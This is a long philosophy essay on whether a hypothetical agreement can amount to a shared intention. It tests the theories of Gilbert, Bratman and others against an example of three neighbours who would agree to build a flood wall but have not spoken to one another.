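# Can hypothetical agreement amount to a shared intention?

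## What the question asks

A shared intention belongs to two or more people together, not just to each of them separately, as when we intend to paint the house together. Philosophers of action use the idea to explain how people who act together differ from people who happen to act side by side. Most of their theories start from commitments that people have actually made, or from plans they have actually formed that fit together. A hypothetical agreement is one that people would make under stated conditions but have not made. The question is whether it could replace those actual commitments and plans, so that a group shares an intention because its members would agree to a plan, even though they have not agreed to anything.

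Three neighbours, Ruth, Omar and Ines, live at the foot of a hill. On Sunday heavy rain will run off the hill and flood all three houses. Each neighbour wants all three houses to stay dry. A wall would keep the water out, and three people could build it in a day. If they all knew about the flood, they would agree to build the wall together on Saturday. None of them knows, and none of them has spoken to the others about it. Do they share an intention to build the wall?

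The natural answer is no, but the neighbours lack several things, and it matters which of them the answer rests on. They do not know a fact about the weather, or what the others would be willing to do, and none of them has decided or promised anything. Theories of shared intention disagree about which of these things a group can lack and still share an intention.

### Intention, agreement and common knowledge

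Wanting a dry house doesn't settle what to do about it, but an intention does. In David Velleman's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* covers, someone who intends to do a thing has weighed the options and settled on one. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, calls an intention a commitment to carrying out a plan of action. On either description, what a person would decide is different from what she has decided. Suppose Ruth would take an umbrella to work if she knew it was going to rain, but she doesn't know and has left it at home. She does not intend to take it. Anyone who thinks the neighbours already share an intention to build the wall has to explain why what people would decide should count for more with three people than it does with one.

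Ruth might instead have decided this morning to take the umbrella if the sky turns grey. She would then have a conditional intention, which is a present intention to do something if a condition holds. The neighbours don't have a conditional intention either, because they have no policy about floods.

People make an agreement at a particular time, when each lets the others know that they accept a plan, on the understanding that the others accept it too. An agreement often produces a shared intention, but either can exist without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* reports examples of both cases from Michael Bratman, who explains shared intentions through the plans of individuals. If you and I promise each other to wash the dishes together but I am lying, we have exchanged promises without sharing an intention. David Hume's two men in a boat row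 together although they have promised each other nothing. So the neighbours' silence does not by itself show that they lack a shared intention. Rowers, however, can see each other pull and adjust their strokes, while nothing Ruth does this week responds to any plan of Omar's about a wall.

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Some authors call this "common ground". The idea entered philosophy with David Lewis's book *Convention* in 1969. Suppose the council posts a flood warning to each of the three houses. All three neighbours now know about the flood, but it is not yet common knowledge, because Ruth may think the other two have heard nothing. If an official reads the warning aloud while the three of them stand together in the road, the flood becomes common knowledge.

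### Why matching attitudes may not be enough

The word "share" has a weak sense and a strong one. Two people who each have a quarter share only the property of having a quarter, while two people who own a single quarter between them share the coin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to warn against confusing a shared intention with two similar intentions. Sentences with "we" can be read either way. Ludwig points out that "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it at some time or other, or that we sang it together.

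John Searle's 1990 paper "Collective Intentions and Actions" opened much of the modern discussion. Searle imagines people scattered about a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain, and dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of their choreography. He looks for the difference between the two cases in what the people intend. Each person caught in the rain intends to reach the shelter whatever the others do, while each dancer runs as part of something the company is doing.

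In 1988 Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller tried to build an attitude like the dancers' out of ordinary intentions and beliefs. On their analysis, a member of a group has the right sort of intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle replies with an example of two groups of business graduates. Both groups have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand and concluded that the best way to help humanity is for each of them to pursue his own selfish interests. In the first group, each graduate intends to help humanity in this way, knows that the others intend the same, and knows that they know it, but they have made no arrangement. The graduates in the second group have the same beliefs and aim, but they have also made a pact that each will help humanity by being selfish. Searle holds that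 only the second group has a collective intention, though the two groups' careers might be identical.

In Tieffenbach's (2013) retelling of the case in *Invisible-hand explanations*, the graduates without a pact have the same ultimate goal and are aware of one another's intentions, but they still do not act together. She adds that the outcome could be just as good without any inclination to ask "what shall we do?" instead of "what shall I do?". Likewise, the neighbours would clearly benefit if the wall went up, but that is no evidence of whether they share an intention to build it.

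Philosophers who accept Searle's verdict explain it in different ways. Searle thinks the second group has a special kind of intention, a "we-intention", that cannot be broken down into ordinary intentions. Ludwig thinks ordinary intentions are enough if each participant intends that all of them bring the thing about by following a plan they share. The graduates in the first group intend nothing about acting together. If Ludwig is right, a pact is one way to give people the required intentions, but there may be others, so the case does not prove that every shared intention needs a pact. It does give good reason to think that people can have matching aims, matching beliefs and knowledge of one another's minds without sharing an intention.

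This is a problem for the idea that information alone could turn the neighbours into a group with an intention. Even if they knew every fact, including the facts about one another, they might still be like the first graduates, each piling up stones along his own boundary because he expects the other two to do the same. If the hypothetical agreement matters, it is because they would agree in the imagined situation, not only because they would know more.

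Ludwig has another case in which matching intentions are not enough for people to act together intentionally. Three inmates of three distant asylums each dream that an angel has ordered them to help blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners whom they will never meet. They escape, plant their explosives in different places on the same day by coincidence, and destroy the bridge. Each believes that he or she is working with others, but they do not destroy it together intentionally, because none of them has any way of thinking about the particular people involved. The saboteurs need some connection to one another, though a slight one can be enough. If one organiser had recruited all three and given each a part in a single plan, Ludwig would say that they had destroyed the bridge together intentionally.

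### Five tests

Ordinary shared intentions, such as an intention to carry a table upstairs together, pass all five tests below. Theorists disagree about whether every shared intention must pass all five.

*Does the state guide each person's planning?* Bratman identifies shared intentions by what they do. They coordinate people's actions and the plans behind those actions, and they give people a settled background for bargaining over details. If I plan to paint the house green all over and you plan to paint it purple all over, we do not yet share an intention to paint it. Suppose Ruth has bought a train ticket to visit her sister on Saturday. If she shared an intention to build the wall, the ticket would conflict with it, and she would have to give one up or ask the others for a different day. As things stand, her plans are consistent and she is merely unlucky.

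Bratman and Margaret Gilbert both require common knowledge for a shared intention. Roelofs's *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups* illustrates why with five friends who each wish that they would all go to the bar together. None knows that the others wish it too, so nobody makes the first move and they all stay at home. Ludwig thinks that the usual requirement is too strong. He describes two thieves who agree to keep to a cover story if the police catch them. Under interrogation each comes to expect that the other will confess, yet each keeps to the story, and intuitively they have frustrated the police together. The example is persuasive against requiring each party to believe that the others will do their part. It gives less support to the claim that the neighbours share an intention, because the thieves had actually made an agreement and each knew of it.

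*May one party demand that another do their part?* In Gilbert's example, Jack and Sue are walking together. If Jack walks too fast for Sue to keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert's explanation is that they have a joint commitment, a single commitment that the parties make together and that none of them can cancel alone. Bratman agrees that obligations usually come with shared intentions but denies that they must. He argues that a pillager and a lazy plunderer can raid a village together, but that because the raid is wicked, neither can owe it to the other to look harder for loot. Gilbert answers that they do owe this to each other, but that the obligation is not moral. If Omar goes fishing on Saturday, Ines has no complaint, moral or non-moral, because he never agreed to help her, even though he would have.

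*Does a shared intention survive one person's change of mind?* Gilbert holds that a party cannot withdraw unless the others agree. Many philosophers find that too strict. Abraham Roth has suggested that a participant might revise the intention alone when circumstances change, and that the others must then go along unless they think he has made a mistake. The case is harder when two people set out to finish a task and both privately lose their resolve. Gilbert thinks they still jointly intend to finish until they say otherwise. Roelofs finds this view appealing but disagrees, arguing that only the commitment they made to each other survives.

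On all of these views, a hypothetical agreement ends differently from a shared intention. Suppose that on Thursday Omar quarrels with Ines so badly that he would refuse to work beside her whatever he knew about the flood. The hypothetical agreement ends at once, although Omar hasn't withdrawn from anything and Ines hasn't released him from anything. Neither of them needs to notice that it has ended.

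*Does it belong to these people as they are?* According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), most theorists accept some version of the claim that all the intentionality an individual has is their own. On one reading, only a person's own states of mind can commit them to a course of action. Even belonging to a group with a purpose may not commit someone to that purpose. The encyclopedia's entry on shared agency describes a physics student whose grant exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student belongs to the country and does useful work on rockets, but cares only about a career and a mortgage, and has no commitment to the race. The intention to build the wall is even further from being Ruth's, Omar's and Ines's own, since it belongs to informed versions of them who do not exist.

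The best challenge to this test comes from philosophers who think that a group can have a mind of its own. Philip Pettit argues for this with an example about voting. Three colleagues will take the train from the airport only if it is safe, quick and scenic. Each thinks it fails on a different one of these counts, so each concludes that they should not take it. But if they vote on each count separately, every count passes by two to one, and the group concludes that it should take the train. A group can therefore reach a judgement that none of its members holds. But it does so through a procedure that its members have actually adopted and votes that they have actually cast, whereas the neighbours have not adopted a procedure or voted.

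### What the neighbours would need

The claim "they would agree" is incomplete without an "if" clause. Three conditions are worth distinguishing because each requires a larger change in the people concerned than the one before.

The smallest change is to let the parties talk. This would be enough for the five friends, since each already wants to go to the bar and only needs to learn that the others do too. It would also be enough for five soldiers whom Roelofs describes. Each has learned separately that an enemy bunker has a weak spot that several attackers could get through but one could not. Their communications have failed, so none knows that the others know, and nobody attacks. They would attack if their radio were restored. Talking would not be enough for the neighbours. If they met on Friday evening, they would discuss something else, because none of them has heard about the flood.

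The neighbours also need the facts. A full-information agreement is a hypothetical agreement on the condition that every party knows all the relevant facts, and the wall is an example. Roelofs distinguishes three reasons why people who all want a result, and all believe that acting jointly would bring it about, may still fail to act: they do not know that the others want and believe the same, they cannot settle on one way of doing it, or each would rather leave the effort to somebody else. Information removes the first obstacle but may not remove the other two. The wall is a favourable example because the neighbours avoid those two only by the stipulation that they would all agree once informed.

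Sometimes people would not agree even if they knew all the facts. If Omar's house stood on a rise and would stay dry, and he did not much mind what happened to the other two, he would still go fishing even if he knew everything. He would agree to build only if he were also wiser or kinder than he is. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, where their wishes agree. This proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, also depends on imagining people changed in ways that go beyond having more information. It is harder to call an agreement Omar's if it depends on his being kinder than if it depends on his having read a weather report.

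### Four jobs for a hypothetical agreement

The boldest claim is that a hypothetical agreement can *constitute* a shared intention. On this view, while the three neighbours are asleep on Friday night and don't know about the flood, they already share an intention to build the wall. The tests count most directly against this claim.

A hypothetical agreement might instead *explain* how a shared intention arises. Suppose Ruth hears about the flood on Saturday morning, works out what the three of them would agree to, and starts laying stones. Omar sees her, draws the same conclusion and picks up a shovel, and Ines follows. By noon they are clearly building a wall together without having negotiated, and the agreement they would have made helps to explain why. Hypothetical agreement has this explanatory role in theories of virtual bargaining, in which people work out what they would agree to and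 then act on it. The resulting intention is actual, and the people who share it are now aware of one another.

Hypothetical agreement might also *justify* an act. Suppose an engineer knows about the flood and piles earth across the three gardens on Saturday while the owners are out. "They would have agreed" is at least the beginning of a defence. That defence can succeed even if no neighbour intended anything, so its success would not show that they shared an intention.

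Finally, a hypothetical agreement can be evidence of what people want. If all three would give up a Saturday for the wall, a council deciding where to spend its money learns how much they care about staying dry. Roelofs's definition of joint desire makes this more exact. Two or more people jointly desire a result when each desires it and they are disposed to form a joint intention to act whenever they jointly believe that the action would bring the result about, provided that they can't do it individually. He adds that they must be able and willing to tell one another what they want and to settle on a plan. If the neighbours meet those conditions, they already jointly desire that their houses stay dry, but they don't yet jointly intend to build a wall, because none of them believes that a wall would keep the houses dry.

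## Gilbert: shared intention as an actual joint commitment

On Margaret Gilbert's theory, the neighbours would not share an intention to build the wall even if they believed it would keep their houses dry, because they have not committed themselves to building anything.

In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) starts from everyday statements of what people intend together, such as "We're going shopping". On her account, people share an intention to do something if and only if they are jointly committed to intend as a body to do it.

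People who intend something "as a body" have to act, as far as they can, as a single agent with that intention would. If Sally and Tim share an intention to go for a walk, their separate movements have to add up to one walk with both of them on it. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) says she does not think a new centre of consciousness arises when people commit themselves jointly.

### How a joint commitment begins and ends

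The simplest commitment is a personal decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and criticises herself when she notices. Even if she chose the place on a whim, walking elsewhere is a mistake until she changes her mind. She can cancel the decision whenever she likes without telling anyone.

Nobody can make or cancel a joint commitment alone. In the basic case, each person openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and it is common knowledge that they have all done so. For example, Bob asks Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she says yes. Neither is committed until she answers, and then both are. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, compares this to two people holding a string taut between them, which neither could do alone.

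For the same reason, she rejects the usual view that an agreement is an exchange of promises. Mike and Jane agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. If they had only exchanged promises, Jane would still be bound by hers after Mike broke his. Gilbert thinks that the obligations of an agreement arise and end together, so she treats an agreement as a joint decision. People can also become jointly committed without making an agreement, as Jake and Kirsten do when Isobel tells them to go to London together and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details.

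A joint commitment gives each party the standing to demand that the others do their part and to rebuke them if they don't, as Sue can rebuke Jack for walking too fast. Gilbert explains that the parties have together settled what each of them is to do, so each can demand the others' actions as partly his own. A robber who says "Hand over your money" can back up the order with a gun, but he has no such standing. Having the standing does not always make a rebuke right. If Queenie and Rom are walking to town together and Queenie slows down, Rom has the standing to rebuke her. He would still have it if she were so sensitive that a rebuke would make her dangerously ill, but he ought to keep quiet.

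Later Queenie stops and says that she is going no further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that. Under what Gilbert calls the concurrence condition, the parties need one another's concurrence to change a shared intention, cancel it or release anyone from it, unless they have some special understanding. Queenie can decide for herself not to walk on, but her decision does not free her from fault. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) gives an example of a special understanding. Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along talking, on the understanding that they will do so only as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop when she likes.

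### The argument against personal intentions

Bratman and many others build shared intentions out of personal ones. Gilbert argues that personal intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared intention.

Gilbert uses the example of a hike to argue that a shared intention doesn't require corresponding personal intentions. Ned and Olive plan to climb to the top of a hill. On the way up, each privately decides to go only halfway, but neither has mentioned it yet. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive replies that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's reply is true. If so, Ned and Olive share an intention to reach the top even though neither personally intends to go that far.

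Gilbert argues from concurrence and obligation that personal intentions are not sufficient for a shared intention. Anyone can drop a personal intention at will, and intending to do something does not by itself mean owing it to anybody. If a shared intention were only a set of personal intentions, Queenie could end it by changing her mind, and Rom would have nothing to complain about.

Bratman rejects the story about the hill, saying that the two no longer share an intention to reach the top once Ned has changed his mind. He also describes two duet singers who make clear to each other that neither is promising anything and that each may change her mind. Gilbert replies that they have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. That reply protects her theory but makes it hard to test, since people who openly disclaim every obligation no longer count against it. She is more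 convincing about Rom, who only needs to say "We're on our way to the shops" to support his complaint, though he could also appeal to an earlier promise or to his having relied on Queenie.

### Coerced agreements and political contracts

Some political philosophers base the duty to obey the state on an agreement. Actual-contract theories hold that citizens have agreed to uphold their institutions. Hypothetical-contract theories hold only that they would agree under suitable conditions, and Ronald Dworkin objects that such a contract is no contract at all. Gilbert defends an actual-contract approach, whose main problem is that few citizens seem to have agreed to anything. A. John Simmons thinks that even apparent agreements would not help, because a citizen whose only alternative is to emigrate is too close to being coerced to agree genuinely.

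Gilbert replies that people can make genuine agreements even under outright coercion, and that these agreements bind them. In one example, Ben agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. According to a common argument, Ben has not really agreed, because a genuine agreement creates a moral obligation and an agreement at gunpoint creates none. Gilbert thinks this argument confuses two kinds of obligation.

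Suppose Sally sees a child fall and break an arm. She ought to help the child immediately. A minute later, an elderly person nearby has a heart attack. Sally is no longer obligated to help the child immediately, so she violates nothing by running to the other patient first. But if she misses a party she had agreed to attend because she is saving a life, she does the right thing and still breaks an agreement. An obligation that comes from an agreement lasts as long as the agreement does, even when there are excellent reasons to break it. Ben has this kind of obligation, though he may have no moral duty to marry Emily. In another of Gilbert's cases, an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he rampages through the house, and she may have a moral duty to break the agreement and escape.

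Ben is committed because he agreed, even if the marriage is a bad idea or Emily's father had no right to ask. The neighbours, by contrast, have every reason to agree but have not done so. If Gilbert is right, the merits of the wall cannot commit them.

In his review of Gilbert's 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, Lefkowitz doubts that a coerced promise gives anyone a reason to keep it. In Gilbert's example, Jack surprises Carol while she is robbing his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. Lefkowitz denies that Jack acts irrationally if he calls them simply because he wants to. On his view, a joint commitment resembles a legal obligation, which may or may not give people a reason to comply. But he agrees that the promise changes something. If another burglar, Fran, had robbed Jack without extracting a promise, it would be more bizarre for her to rebuke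 him for calling the police than for Carol to do so. Fran's rebuke would be just as bizarre if she pointed out that Jack would have promised had she held a gun to him too.

### Applying the account to the wall

On Friday night the neighbours don't meet the first condition, because none of them is ready to be committed to building a wall. Ruth would be ready if she knew about the flood, but she has never thought about a wall. No one has expressed readiness either, so the neighbours can't have common knowledge that they have done so.

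Now suppose each of them gets a private letter about the flood. All three think of a wall and become ready to build it together. Like the five friends who each wanted to go to the bar, they still have no joint commitment, because nobody has expressed this readiness.

Suppose instead that an official reads the warning aloud to all three in the road and adds, truthfully, that they would all agree to build a wall. Even the hypothetical agreement is now common knowledge. This is still not enough for Gilbert in the basic case, because the neighbours themselves haven't spoken. It would not be enough if they ought to agree, either. Gilbert imagines a drowning person whom only two particular people can save, and only if they develop a plan jointly. They may be morally required to make the plan, but they are not yet jointly committed, because a joint commitment has to come from the parties' own wills.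 If Ruth asks "Shall we start at eight on Saturday?" and the other two nod, all three are jointly committed, and Omar can no longer simply decide to go fishing instead.

In a footnote, Gilbert allows that there may be special cases where people become jointly committed without expressing readiness. The scene in the road might be one, since everyone there can see that everyone is ready. The exception would not cover Friday night, when the neighbours are not ready.

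Gilbert also allows people to delegate. If Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they will go and he agrees, he can then commit them both by deciding alone. If Ruth and Omar had asked Ines last year to make decisions about flooding for all three of them, and she had accepted, her deciding on a wall on Friday could apparently give them a shared intention while the other two were asleep. The neighbours might even have agreed last year to do whatever they would all accept if they knew the facts. Then a hypothetical agreement would help determine what they were committed to, but only because they had actually given it that role. Even so, it is doubtful that they would intend to build a wall in particular until somebody worked out what they would accept.

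### Tacit agreement and large populations

Tacit agreement is a harder case for Gilbert, because people can commit themselves without mentioning a plan. According to Lefkowitz, she accepts that people can express readiness through their actions, sometimes over a long time, and that they need not enter a joint commitment deliberately. But they must be aware that their actions will affect what they owe to others.

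Suppose the neighbours have cleared the ditch behind their houses together every October for years, and anyone who misses a year apologises. They may well be jointly committed to keeping the ditch clear, although they have never discussed it. They might even be jointly committed to protecting their houses from water. In that case, Omar would need a better reason than a whim to reject Ruth's proposal of a wall, because Gilbert holds that a party to a shared intention is already committed not to reject another party's reasonable proposals capriciously. But he would not yet be committed to the wall. Nor would the neighbours have tacitly accepted everything that they would accept if somebody asked. The requirement of awareness rules this out, because none of them thought that clearing the ditch committed them to a wall.

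Gilbert thinks that even people who will never meet can be jointly committed. According to Lefkowitz, Gilbert requires them all to think of the population under a common description, such as "people living on the island". They must all be ready to enter the commitment with everyone who fits the description, and must all have expressed that readiness. Finally, this must be common knowledge throughout the population.

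Whether a given population meets these conditions is an empirical question, and in a large country common knowledge is probably the hardest to establish. An islander can see that others pay their taxes and obey the law, but Gilbert herself says that people sometimes obey only out of fear, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they are ready to uphold the island's institutions or would readily abandon them. If the islanders fail the conditions, they have no joint commitment on her theory, even if they would all willingly make one.

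### Counterexamples

Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, argue that a joint commitment is neither sufficient nor necessary for a shared intention. In their first case, a wartime government asks for volunteers to build a bridge, and every volunteer is a conscientious objector who privately intends to thwart the war effort. The volunteers agree with one another to build the bridge as a team, but then they lose equipment and mix the concrete wrongly, so the bridge is never finished. It seems obvious to Kopec and Miller that the volunteers never shared an intention to build it. Yet the volunteers made the kind of public agreement that, for Gilbert, creates a joint commitment.

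Gilbert says that each party must be "indeed personally ready" for the commitment. Kopec and Miller consider whether she could use this to exclude the saboteurs, by saying that only people who intend at the outset to do the work are ready. In reply, they first change the story so that the volunteers are sincere at the start and turn to sabotage only when they learn that the war is unjust. The team still seems to lack the shared intention. They also argue that it would be strange for personal intentions to matter so much when a shared intention begins and not at all afterwards.

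Gilbert may do better to distinguish being ready to be bound from intending to comply. Ben could sincerely accept an obligation to marry Emily while planning to run away. In a footnote to her discussion of coercion, Gilbert also questions whether people can coherently set out to avoid the commitment while going through the motions of agreeing. On this reply, the saboteurs are jointly committed, and Gilbert has to say that they share an intention to build the bridge. That is consistent with what she says about Ned and Olive, but it is a serious drawback, because an intention that every member is secretly working against does little to explain what the group does.

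In Kopec and Miller's second case, a supermarket manager offers two strangers a $500 gift certificate each if they can bring four ice cream sundae ingredients to a particular checkout within twenty seconds of a buzzer. Two of the ingredients are on one side of the shop and two on the other. The buzzer sounds before the strangers can talk. Each runs to the nearer side and glances back to check that the other is doing the same, and they succeed. Kopec and Miller conclude that the strangers shared an intention without being jointly committed, because if one of them had wandered off to do her own shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her.

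Gilbert could insist that he would have had that standing. Kopec and Miller reply that his irritation would be understandable without being justified. If a rebuke does seem justified, they suspect the reason is an ordinary moral duty to help someone when helping is easy. They suggest replacing the money with congratulations over the loudspeaker, and they expect that a rebuke would then no longer seem justified. Gilbert might also say that the strangers expressed their readiness when they glanced back, much as Jake and Kirsten did with their pleased looks.

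That last reply is not available in a case Miller describes in *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's essay collection of the same name. John and Mary are strangers locked in adjacent hotel rooms, unable to communicate. A dispenser in the wall between them will give each of them a chocolate bar if both put in their keys within five minutes. It is common knowledge between them that each wants a bar and can do this. Both put in their keys, and Miller calls this a joint action. Gilbert could deny this and say that John and Mary are like Searle's business graduates without a pact, each doing what makes sense given what he or she expects of the other.

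If Miller is right, people can act together without expressing readiness. But John and Mary each actually intend to use a key, and each knows what the other wants. The neighbours are in a similar position after the official has read the warning aloud, if each then intends to help, but on Friday night they have neither the intentions nor the knowledge.

### Experiments on intuitions about joint commitment

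Gilbert and Bratman disagree about Ned and Olive largely because their intuitions differ. This matters especially for Gilbert, who holds that the parties to a shared intention themselves understand that it obliges them. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested her view on members of the public in three preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans in advance.

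In the first experiment, 92 people recruited online each read one of three stories. In the first story, Ned and Olive plan to climb a hill and neither changes their mind. In the second, both secretly decide to stop halfway, as in Gilbert's example. In the third, they have no joint plan and happen to be on the same hill. In every story, Olive tells Pam that "our intention" is to hike to the top. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they agreed that Olive's statement was accurate, and that Ned and Olive had a commitment and an obligation to walk to the top. Gilbert's theory predicts similar ratings for the first two stories and lower ratings for the third.

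The second experiment, with 91 people, replaced "our intention" with the more ordinary "We will walk to the top of the hill." The third, with 63 people, used a five-set tennis match that both players secretly decide to cut short, and left out the story with no joint plan. Mean agreement was as follows.

| Experiment and question | Joint plan, no change of mind | Joint plan, both secretly change their minds | No joint plan |
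|---|---|---|---|
| 1: statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| 1: commitment | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| 2: statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| 2: commitment | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| 3: statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | – |
| 3: commitment | 3.70 | 2.83 | – |

In the hill story, secret changes of mind sharply lowered agreement that Olive's statement was accurate and that the two had a commitment. The answers were then close to those for people with no joint plan. Michael and Butterfill report one of these small gaps, 2.43 against 2.86, as statistically significant. However, the test statistic they give is far too large for the small effect size they report with it, and in their discussion they say they found no such difference. In the tennis story, agreement that there was a commitment dropped significantly, but agreement that the statement was accurate did not. This fits Gilbert's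 view of shared intention but not her view of commitment.

Answers about obligation did not differ significantly between the stories in any of the experiments. They also did not predict whether participants thought the statement was accurate, although Gilbert holds that shared intention entails obligation. Answers about commitment did predict answers about accuracy in the hill scenario, where they accounted for a little over a fifth of the variation, but not in the tennis court scenario.

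These results undermine Gilbert's use of Ned and Olive as a case on which everyone will agree, but they do not refute her theory. Participants may have taken "obligation" to mean something moral and too serious to apply to a walk, and the experiments asked about commitment in general rather than joint commitment. Some participants may also have judged Olive less favourably because she misled Pam. Michael and Butterfill add that both parties had changed their minds in every story of this kind, so Gilbert could still be right that one party cannot cancel a shared intention alone.

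In earlier work, Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar found that people thought a participant should tell a partner before leaving a joint activity but did not have to ask permission, which counts against the concurrence condition. Guido Löhr objected that they had used "should" in one question and "have to" in the other. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar defend their conclusions with further experiments in *Response to Löhr*.

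Michael and Butterfill's results concern whether an actual plan can outlast the personal intentions behind it, not whether people share an intention when they would agree to a plan but have not. If a plan cannot outlast those intentions, and Bratman is right about the hill, then a shared intention depends more closely on what each person intends now, and on Friday night Ruth, Omar and Ines intend nothing about a wall.

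## Bratman and conditional intentions: actual plans that fit together

Bratman builds shared intentions out of personal intentions, which Gilbert thinks cannot be done. On Bratman's view, people share an intention when each intends something about what they do together and these intentions are connected in the right way.

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, explains the view with an example in which he and his wife cook dinner together while their neighbour cooks separately. A first attempt to explain the difference says that Shapiro and his wife each intend that they cook dinner. "They cook" has to be neutral about whether the two cooperate, because an intention to cook cooperatively would already contain the idea that Bratman wants to explain.

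This first attempt is too weak. Shapiro could fulfil his intention by seizing his wife's hands and chopping the vegetables with them. To exclude this, each must intend that they cook by way of both their intentions. This still allows trickery. If she plans to deglaze the pan with water and he secretly swaps the water for wine, she acts on her intention to cook, but not in the way she planned. So each must also intend that their subplans, the detailed plans for how to cook, fit together. The subplans need not fit yet, as long as both are committed to resolving any conflict.

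Two people therefore share an intention to do something when:

1. Each intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both of their intentions, and by way of subplans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

To act together, people must also respond to each other as they plan and act. On Bratman's view, two singers who planned a duet together do not sing it together if they time their entrances by their watches without listening to each other.

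The neighbours fail the first condition because none of them intends that they build a wall. But while Shapiro gives the conditions as necessary and sufficient, Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient in his 2014 book *Shared Agency*. He leaves open whether some other set of attitudes could play the same role. So even though the neighbours fail his conditions, a hypothetical agreement might still amount to a shared intention if it could do what intentions do.

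### Why obligation is not one of the conditions

None of the conditions mentions obligation. Gilbert complains that Bratman therefore cannot explain why Sue is entitled to rebuke Jack for walking too fast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman replies by appealing to T. M. Scanlon's moral principle that people should live up to the expectations about their actions that they have intentionally created in others. People who share an intention usually create such expectations, so they usually have obligations to one another. The principle does not cover wicked projects such as the pillager and plunderer's raid.

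Gilbert thinks that even the raiders have obligations to each other, but her explanation depends on her idea of a joint commitment. The encyclopedia raises the worry that this idea may redescribe the obligation without explaining it. Bratman does have an explanation, but it makes Sue's complaint look much like that of anyone whose expectations have been disappointed.

The two theories are closer in practice than this dispute suggests. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, points out that both require people to persist through difficulties, be flexible about their roles and help one another. He thinks the real difference is how the shared state ends. On Bratman's theory, any party can end a shared intention by dropping their own part of it, which Gilbert's concurrence condition rules out.

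The dispute makes no difference to the neighbours' case. Under Scanlon's principle, Ines has no complaint against Omar either, since he hasn't led anyone to expect his help.

### What intentions do

Rachar (2023), in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, describes what intentions do in an individual's life. An intention settles what to do by tending to cause the action and by leading the person to regard the matter as closed for the time being. It also puts her under rational pressure to look for means to what she intends, to keep her intentions consistent with her beliefs and with one another, and not to drop an intention for no reason.

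Unlike intentions, desires can conflict without making a person irrational. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, imagines someone who says, "We intend to go to Vegas by car," but insists that he won't drive, even though he knows his only companion can't. His intentions conflict. If he merely wanted to go to Vegas and also wanted not to drive, his desires would compete, as people's desires often do. Roth concludes that each participant in a shared activity is personally committed to it, because otherwise the speaker could blame the conflict on the group and see no problem in his own thinking.

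If Ruth knew about the flood on Friday night, she would intend that the three of them build a wall. That doesn't conflict with her train ticket for Saturday or lead her to look for stones, and she isn't making a mistake by having no stones. An intention that she would have, but lacks, serves none of the functions that Rachar describes.

Ruth's existing disposition to build the wall is an actual fact about her, but it is a disposition to form an intention after hearing some news. If the news never comes, the disposition does not affect her plans for the week, whereas an intention to build the wall would have affected them from the moment she formed it.

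### Intending what other people will do

Bratman's first condition seems to require each participant to intend what everyone will do. But if intending something settles it, having that intention seems to mean deciding for the others. Ruth would have to intend that all three neighbours build a wall, even though whether Omar and Ines build is up to them. David Velleman pressed this objection against Bratman, and Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, calls it the settling problem.

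One solution relies on prediction. I can intend to sunbathe this afternoon, even though I don't control the weather, if I can reasonably expect sun. In the same way, perhaps I can intend that we do something if I can predict that you will intend it too.

Roth doubts that this is how partners see each other. In his example, I know that you care about a political cause but would never get round to protesting. I suggest lunch and a film downtown, with a gap between them, because I predict that we will come across the demonstration and you will join in. Although I do not coerce you and you do join in, Roth thinks my earlier intention that we join the protest was not a commitment to protesting together with you, because I was using you for my own purposes, even if kindly.

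He also argues that the strategy undermines itself. Before I rely on your intention, I need to think it will succeed, and it will succeed only if I intend the same thing. So I have to predict my own intention before I can form it, but once I have predicted it, I have nothing left to decide.

Bratman's own version avoids this. I need to believe only that you will intend that we do it *if I intend it too*, so the matter remains open until I decide. Roth admits he has not refuted this version, but he objects that each of us then sees himself as settling what we do and can never see the other in quite the same way.

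Here a hypothetical fact does have a role in Bratman's theory. If Ruth learned about the flood and knew that the other two would join her if she decided on a wall, she could reasonably intend that the three of them build it. The fact that they would join her would give her grounds for the intention, but she would still have to form it.

Roth's own solution is that one person can act directly on another's intention. If I let you choose where we eat on your birthday and you choose an Indian restaurant, your decision settles what I do, just as my own earlier decision would have, and I don't make a fresh one. Your authority has limits, because I can revise the plan if I learn that the restaurant is closed or that you ignored my interests. Such authority doesn't always come from consent. People usually obtain consent by talking, which is already something they do together, and two people can start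 a game of chess without anything like a promise.

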